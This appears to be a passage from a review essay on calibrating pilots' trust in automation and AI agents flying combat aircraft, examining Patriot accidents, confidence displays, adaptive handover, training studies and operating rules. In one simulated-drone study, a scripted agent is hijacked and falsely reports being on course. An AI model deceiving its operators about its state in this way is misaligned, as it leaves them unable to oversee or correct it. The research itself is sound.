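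Investigators also usually have no measure of trust. They have switch positions, voice recordings and, if the crew survived, interviews with the crew, conducted by people who may soon discipline them. Inferring trust from behaviour is even riskier after an accident than in an experiment, because the investigator has chosen the case for its bad outcome.

### Does overtrust explain an accident?

Some explanations that blame overtrust are circular. Their only evidence that the operators trusted the machine too much is that they relied on it and it was wrong. This reasoning would fit any accident in which automation failed and a person did not step in, and it draws attention away from whoever built the machine, wrote the rules or shortened the training.

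Attributing the Patriot accidents to misplaced trust can hide their earlier causes. General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, was concerned about operators' "absolute trust in automation". But the Army had taught them to trust the system and had not told them what its own tests had found about misclassification. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, because the causes went back to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a later case, in which the Navy shot down one of its own jets. A Navy investigation found a long history of rushed training and failed equipment.

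The NTSB says designers should limit the consequences of human error, whatever its cause. By that reasoning, better criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles would have saved the Tornado despite the Patriot crew's misplaced trust in the system, and a check against a second sensor could have stopped MCAS even if the pilots were confused.

Hawley nevertheless finds the concept useful, and his work suggests three replies. One is that design faults and overtrust can both help explain the same accident. Patriot's broad criteria explain why the wrong symbol appeared, and the crew's training to trust the system helps explain why nobody questioned it in the minute available. Fixing the criteria would remove that error but leave crews just as unprepared for the next one. Similar mistakes were still too common in a later test of software meant to correct the problems of 2003, and Hawley found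 that the crews' training had again been inadequate.

Hawley also argues that the concept can predict accidents, which would answer the charge of circularity because a prediction is made before the outcome is known. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of the dangers of Patriot's automatic mode, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that it had "predicted everything that happened". This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Hawley is reporting praise for his own paper, which he did not publish until 2005, and because a general warning can seem more precise once the details of an accident are known. He also says that people in his field can predict the kinds of errors well but their timing and number poorly.

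The most persuasive reply is that people can also trust a machine too little. Hawley points out that operators who supervised Patriot too closely would be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack. Someone who blamed the 2003 accidents purely on automation might remove the automatic mode and lose the defence it provides against such an attack. Aiming for calibrated trust would at least lead designers to consider when crews should rely on that mode.

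To attribute an accident to misplaced trust, investigators need evidence that other people would have trusted the system less. They could mix recordings of the original crew's screens with recordings of real threats and show them to trained crews who do not know the outcome. If most of those crews also fired at the Tornado, the training and the display would be mainly at fault. If most held fire, the original crew's trust would be a better explanation. Investigators of a crash in an AI-flown fighter could run the same test if the aircraft had recorded both what the display showed the pilot and what the agent commanded.

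## Displays, training and limits on use that shape trust

Patriot's missile icons did not show operators the computer's confidence level. Showing it might have helped, and researchers have tested this remedy and several others, including warnings, training and changes to how the automation flies. Most of the tests took place in simulators, and few compared people's trust with the system's performance.

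### Showing how sure the system is

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots a neural network that helped them detect and deal with ice forming on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continual updates of its confidence in its own performance. Taylor describes the display as a trend showing the current confidence and its recent history.

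A changing figure can improve the resolution of trust. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time in half of all icing encounters and 65% of the time in the other half, while a pilot working alone would be right 75% of the time in both. A pilot who knows only the aid's 80% average will always follow it and be right 80% of the time. A pilot who can tell the two kinds of encounter apart will follow the aid only in the first kind and be right 85% of the time.

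The pilots who saw the changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The last result is the most direct evidence of calibration because it compares pilots' beliefs about the aid with its actual performance. The reduction in stalls shows that the difference also affected how they flew.

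A display could be much less useful to a pilot in a dogfight than in icing conditions. A pilot dealing with ice usually has time to read the display and try a second response, but a pilot in a dogfight may have only a second or two, most of it already committed to something else.

### Warnings only when trust looks wrong

*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that continually monitoring a confidence display can increase workload, and that researchers have therefore turned to systems that choose when to show it. One such system, Pred-RC, decides whether to present a cue by predicting how likely a person is to rely on the machine with and without it.

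Okamura and Yamada tested a simpler version in their online drone experiment. Participants looked for potholes at checkpoints along a road, choosing at each one between the drone's automatic inspection and their own. After six checkpoints in good weather, a thunderstorm cut the drone's accuracy to 50%. All participants could see an on-screen indicator of the drone's reliability throughout. Four of the five groups also received a cue if they chose automatic inspection during the storm and had already done so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints.

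| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct results, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |

The indicator alone hardly changed what people did. The group without cues kept choosing automatic inspection for most checkpoints in the storm, although thunder, poor visibility and the indicator all pointed to a problem. Okamura and Yamada suggest that these participants noticed the indicator but had too little time to work out what it meant for their results.

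All four groups with cues inspected by hand more often in the storm than before it, but only the group with the written message did so significantly more than the group without cues. That group was also significantly better at telling potholes from clear road on a statistical measure of discrimination, though the differences in the percentage of correct results were not significant. Taylor's slides summarise the experiment as showing that any cue improved calibration, which is a broader claim than these results support.

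People who inspected by hand in the storm were right about 88% of the time, so doing every inspection by hand would have raised accuracy from 60% to about 88%. Even the written message closed less than half of that gap. The message may also have worked as an instruction, since participants could obey "This choice might not be a good idea" without thinking differently about the drone. Okamura and Yamada inferred trust from choices, so they could not tell obedience from a change of belief. The experiment tested only overtrust, and 78 of the 194 people who started did not get far enough to be counted.

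In a fighter, the software would have to estimate when the agent was worse than the pilot, and its errors would accumulate. Suppose a pilot relies wrongly on the agent in 5% of decisions, and the software flags 90% of these but also flags 10% of the pilot's sound decisions. Only about a third of its warnings would be correct. Pilots switched off older ground-warning systems that gave repeated false alarms, and they might do the same with this one.

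### A display for a pilot whose aircraft is dogfighting

SoarTech designed a system called TrustMATE for the pilot who rides in an aircraft while an agent fights. Taylor describes a loop that runs throughout the fight:

1. Sensors and software estimate the pilot's trust from signs such as heart rate, eye movements, takeovers and attention to other tasks.
2. Separate software estimates the agent's trustworthiness from its record in similar situations.
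3. The system compares the two estimates.
4. It changes the display to bring the pilot's trust closer to the agent's performance.

The signs in the first step, like trust questionnaires, do not use the same units as a win rate, so the system may detect that trust is falling but not whether it is too low.

The pilots the designers interviewed cared about safety, the agent's performance, who had the advantage, and how these were changing. The team used virtual reality to build a helmet display that would stay in view when the pilot's head turned. A ring in the middle was orange when the agent was flying and green when the pilot was. Three other elements showed the information about trust.

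| Element | What it shows | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Situation indicator | Whether the agent considers itself offensive, neutral or defensive, and which way this is moving | Pilots found it useful, and some wanted it only when the agent was on the defensive |
| Win estimate | A figure such as "75% chance of win in next 30 seconds" | It was hard to compute, and useful only if reliable |
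| Manoeuvre warning | The direction and strength of a coming turn, with a sound for high g-forces | It was not fully working when pilots tried it |

The pilots who wanted to see the situation indicator only in trouble were asking for much the same thing as Okamura and Yamada's cues.

A win estimate is hard to use on its own. If the AI has a 75% chance of winning within 30 seconds, the pilot still needs to know how much of the remaining 25% is the chance of being shot down and how much is the chance that the fight continues. The estimate also omits the pilot's own chance of winning after taking over.

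If the estimate is accurate, the agent wins about 75% of its fights when the display reads 75. To confirm this to within five percentage points, a test team would need nearly 300 independent fights at that reading. A simulator can supply that many in an afternoon, but live flight can't, so the first pilots to see the estimate in flight would be relying on a figure that engineers had checked almost entirely in simulation.

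Smoothing the agent's rapid reassessments so that pilots can follow them also delays the display. If the display shows the average of the last four seconds and the agent's true chance of success suddenly drops from 90% to 30%, it will still read 60% two seconds later. In a close fight, the pilot may most need to act during that delay.

SoarTech also depended on the companies that built the agents, because only the agents could supply their own assessments and planned turns. Different agents did not produce equivalent data. A pilot who had learned what "defensive" meant with one developer's agent might have to relearn it with another's, even though the symbol was the same. Taylor thought a good win estimate would probably combine the agent's self-assessment with an outside one.

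Taylor also warns that a poor display can lower trust in an agent that is flying well. This differs from lowering trust on purpose, which calibration sometimes requires. The slides report pilots' opinions of the display but include no measurements of whether it made their trust better match the agent's performance.

### Who decides when the machine takes over

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, reports a 2025 US Army experiment on two other design choices: how much the automation reveals about its reasons, and whether it asks before taking over a task. Twenty-four Army aviators worked at a desktop computer in four ten-minute sessions, watching warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks, all at the same time. Software estimated their workload from the demands of the tasks and offered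 to take one over when the estimate became too high.

In two of the four sessions, a panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would act. In the other two, the aviators saw only the switches. The sessions also differed in who controlled the handover of tasks. In voluntary sessions, a switch changed colour to suggest a handover and the aviator decided whether to make it. In forced sessions, the software took over tasks and returned them without the aviator's approval.

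Voluntary handover significantly raised a combined measure of trust based on questionnaires, use of the automation and gaze. When the researchers examined each part separately, the only significant difference was in how much aviators looked at the fuel task while it was automated, about 13% of the time with voluntary handover and 26% with forced. Trust again appeared in behaviour but not in questionnaire answers, though there is another possible explanation. The gaze measure may depend on how long a task stayed automated, which the aviator controlled under voluntary handover and the software controlled under forced handover.

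The result also cannot show that trust was better calibrated, although Vogl and colleagues describe it that way. They held the automation's performance at about 80% throughout (85% for the target task), so less checking could mean that aviators had stopped wasting attention or that they had begun to miss faults.

A more basic problem with the findings on the panel is that Vogl and colleagues' averages are mostly in the opposite direction to their conclusions. They conclude that the panel increased workload, made multitasking less efficient and left aviators less able to predict what would happen next, and they recommend hiding such information by default in demanding phases of flight.

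| Average score | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Watching the warning lights (higher is better) | 65 | 67 |
| Predicting what comes next (higher is better) | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Understanding the situation (higher is better) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Workload questionnaire (lower is better) | 61 | 61 |

Only the score for understanding supports the recommendation. The researchers had reversed some of the performance scores so that a higher number meant a higher workload, and misreading them could explain the contradiction. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment gives little reason to abandon the advice in an earlier review from the same laboratory. In that review, *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, Vogl, D’Alessandro and colleagues (2024) called it crucial for pilots to know what the automation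 is doing and what it will do shortly.

The evidence for asking first is better. Understanding scores averaged 0.84 with voluntary handover and 0.64 with forced handover. The test itself may explain part of that gap, since one question was which tasks had been automated, and people remember their own decisions more easily than a computer's. But a pilot who takes over from an agent needs to know which tasks it was doing. Forced takeover still has a place where there is no time to ask. Squadron pilots came to trust Auto GCAS highly, although it takes control without requesting their consent.

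### Training people to expect mistakes

Training could correct trust before a flight without adding anything to the cockpit. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) compared three kinds of training in 30 teams flying a simulated drone. Each team had a navigator, a photographer and a pilot. The navigators and photographers were 60 volunteers who believed the pilot was a computer program, but it was a researcher in another room following a script.

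After training, each team flew five 40-minute missions and photographed up to 13 targets in each. From the second mission on, some failures affected equipment, such as a screen that lost its flight data, and others affected the supposed agent, which misunderstood messages. In the last mission, the agent appeared to be hijacked and flew towards an enemy position while reporting that it was on course.

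Ten teams had ordinary training. Ten had calibration training, in which they learned that the agent was "still in development" and made mistakes, and then saw it fail to answer a message until they sent it again. The last ten had coordination training, in which the agent set an example by passing on information early and asking for what it needed after 20 seconds instead of 60.

By the end, teams given calibration training agreed more strongly than the others with the statement "I trusted the pilot", even though the agent had failed in every group. A longer questionnaire about the agent's ability, integrity and benevolence showed no significant difference. The calibration-trained teams were no better than the ordinary group at overcoming failures or photographing targets. Teams given coordination training photographed targets more efficiently than the ordinary group. They were also more likely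 to overcome the agent's failures, a result the researchers had expected from calibration training.

Johnson and colleagues interpret the steadier trust as a sign of better calibration. They may be right, if people who expect a few failures don't overreact to them. But nobody compared the ratings with the agent's actual reliability, and it isn't clear that trust should stay steady after a hijacking. A warning that the agent makes mistakes might even lead people to excuse each one.

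Pilots who know an agent's weaknesses may still not know what to do about them. The coordination teams had practised a routine that exposed trouble early, because a missing reply stood out. A fighter pilot might gain more from rehearsing a takeover when an agent loses its target than from being told in a briefing that this sometimes happens.

### Changing how the aircraft flies

The measures so far are meant to change the person. Taylor's slides list another approach, changing the AI's behaviour. Researchers at Georgia Tech did this with safety margins that depended on where the operator was looking.

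In their first study, described in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues had 28 people play an intelligence analyst in a simulated aircraft that an automated pilot flew. The participants had to identify ships, and enemy ships damaged the aircraft if it came within range. In one mode, the participant had to steer around the danger. In the other, the automated pilot did this using a form of run-time assurance.

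The protection greatly reduced damage, but sometimes the software could not find a safe path and flew on into enemy range without warning. Operators who did not step in took damage, and said in interviews that their trust fell afterwards. Agbeyibor and colleagues describe this as better calibration, but it came only after the failure, and a warning would have been useful before it.

They also tested how well operators followed the situation. When there were many ships, 70% passed a test question without the protection and 44% with it. The question was different in each mode, so the gap may not mean that protection makes people inattentive. One question was how many red targets had appeared, and the other was which quarter of the search area had been emptiest, which may be harder to remember. Operators looked at the main display just as much in both modes.

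The protection had a price in time, because the automated pilot slowed down and took long detours. Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions*, tried to reduce it. Their method limits how quickly the aircraft may use up its safety margin:

rate at which the margin shrinks ≤ α × margin

Suppose the margin is the distance to an enemy's range, and α is 0.1 per second. At 1,000 metres the aircraft may close at up to 100 metres per second, and at 200 metres at only 20. It slows as it approaches and, in theory, never enters that range. A larger α permits a faster approach and a later turn. In the new version, α rose while the operator looked at the main display and fell when the operator looked elsewhere. It was updated every 30 milliseconds and could grow to 100 times its starting value, but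 never fall below that starting value.

Twenty-one people tried all three modes. Missions averaged 229 seconds without protection, 367 seconds (60% longer) with a fixed α, and 241 seconds (5% longer) with an adaptive α. Both kinds of protection almost eliminated damage.

It is less clear that attention was responsible. The adaptive mode also allowed much larger values of α than the fixed mode, and the experiment had no mode with a large fixed α. If such a mode had been equally quick and safe, the eye tracking would have added nothing. Gaze is a rough sign of attention, since people can look at a display while thinking about something else.

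Jimenez Cortes and colleagues did not measure trust, but their approach partly avoids the need to. A pilot's excessive trust would do less harm if the agent flew more cautiously whenever the pilot looked away. In a dogfight, however, caution can also be dangerous. An agent that became too cautious whenever the pilot turned to the wider battle would fly worst when it was supposed to fly alone.

### Can a display raise trust that the agent does not deserve?

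The main objection to confidence scores and explanations is that they may make a system more convincing whether or not it is right. Pilots would then trust bad agents more, as well as good ones. A recent study, *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, notes that people often follow AI advice even when it contradicts their own judgement. The study asked users whether their trust matched the system's performance but did not measure that performance, and a person who trusts a system too much would probably answer yes.

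Another icing experiment supports the objection. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* compared three groups of nine pilots over 20 simulated approaches each. One group had no aid, another had a status display, and the third had a command display. Both aids helped when their information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots with an aid did worse than those without one. The harm was particularly large with the command display, which may be quicker to follow than a description but gives the pilot less to check.

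So whether an aid is worth having depends on how often it is right. If accurate information gains a pilot an amount G on average and inaccurate information costs an amount C, the aid helps overall only if it is accurate in more than this share of cases:

C / (G + C)

If being misled costs three times as much as good advice gains, the information must be accurate more than 75% of the time.

McGuirl and Sarter's results answer part of the objection. Pilots with the confidence display became better at estimating their aid's accuracy and quicker to abandon a failing response, which would not be expected if the display had only made the aid more persuasive. Okamura and Yamada found something like the opposite of the objection, since a display that openly showed poor reliability did not put most people off. In the Army experiment, the explanatory panel did not significantly change trust. A display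 therefore does not automatically raise trust, but none of these three experiments used a display that showed more confidence than the system's performance justified.

An inaccurate confidence display matters most when an agent moves from a simulator to an aircraft. The agent may learn to estimate its chances of winning from the same simulated fights in which it learned to fly. If a real sensor then misplaces the target, the agent could fly worse while its display still shows a 90% chance. Suppose its true chance is 60% and the pilot's is 80%. A pilot who has no display and thinks the agent wins about three fights in four would correctly take over, but a pilot who believed the display would leave the agent in control. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, similarly argue that people must recalibrate their trust when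 a system's performance fluctuates or conflicts with other information. To do that, a pilot needs some evidence that does not come from the agent.

Researchers could test whether a pilot's trust is well calibrated by deliberately making the display wrong in some simulated fights. A pilot with well-calibrated trust would follow the display's win estimate when it matched the view outside and begin to doubt it when it did not.

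### What has been tried in the air

Smith and Schnell tested their attention system during live combat manoeuvres. Published results for the other measures aimed at the pilot (the confidence display, the cues, SoarTech's helmet symbols, the handover methods and the team training) come only from simulators or desktop computers. Limits on the aircraft, such as the X-62A safety trips described by The Air Current, have a much longer record in flight.

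A pilot in a hard turn may not be able to read a small number but would still hear a sound. Margins that follow the operator's gaze need a working eye tracker, and eye tracking often failed in NASA's helicopter tests. The software would need a rule for when tracking fails. The cautious rule is to assume that the pilot is looking away, but if tracking failed that often, the aircraft would fly slowly much of the time.

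### Tying permission to the task and the pilot's attention

Operating rules can limit how much pilots rely on AI, whatever they believe about it. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Greg Search (2026) proposes a manual for commanding AI-flown aircraft. He is a test pilot and was the first in the US Air Force to operate the YFQ-42A, one of its collaborative combat aircraft. The proposal is his own and is not official policy.

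The manual would classify tasks by how hard they are for the agent, because this can differ greatly from their difficulty for a person. Search gives the example of a patrol area that loses one corner. A human pilot would adjust the route without much thought, but an agent might cut across the corner to cover more ground. During the first live flight of the aircraft's shared autonomy software, the task was only to hold a height and speed inside a mapped area, but Search had to intervene with a safe heading when the aircraft made an inappropriate turn.

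Search suggests using simulators to map how reliable an agent is at each task, which would make risk a probability instead of a gut feeling. He warns that commanders must also compare the sensor data in training with the data in live missions. He wants one manual to cover different aircraft that share the same software. That would spread updates quickly, but it could hide real differences, because the same agent may perform well with one aircraft's sensors and badly with another's.

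The manual would also account for the operator's attention. Search estimates that someone supervising fixed patrols from the ground might manage hundreds of aircraft, while a fighter pilot racing to an interception might give only one command every five minutes. If a task needs a decision every minute, that pilot would miss about four in five. The manual would rate such a task as harder for the agent, even though the agent hadn't changed. This rule is consistent with several of the experiments, which suggest that a safe degree of reliance depends on what else the pilot has to do.

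Search's most debatable idea is that operators should expect surprising behaviour and judge it on its merits, because an agent may find good solutions that a person would not. Pilots usually treat a surprise as a malfunction. If nine in ten surprising manoeuvres are sound and one is a fault, interrupting every surprise is worthwhile only if letting a fault continue is more than nine times as bad as spoiling a good manoeuvre. That would be true close to another aircraft, where the fault could cause a collision, and perhaps not in empty sky. But judging a manoeuvre on its merits takes attention, which the busiest pilots don't have, so they would need simple rules set in advance, such as always interrupting within a certain distance of friendly aircraft.

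Search says Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of operating manuals for collaborative combat aircraft, and that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons covers these aircraft. The directive's 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It also calls for realistic testing, training, and controls that a trained operator can readily understand and use to switch functions on and off. It does not set a level of trust that a pilot must have. Search would not change the directive, arguing that a policy document is the wrong place for rules about particular tasks.

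The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning applies to civil aviation, so it does not govern fighters. It classifies systems by how they work with the human, from assistance to teamwork. Its objectives include clear explanations for the user and a warning when the system is operating in unsafe conditions. Like the American directive, it deals mainly with what the person can see and do. A cockpit could meet both sets of requirements and its pilot could still overestimate the agent after a hundred good simulated fights.
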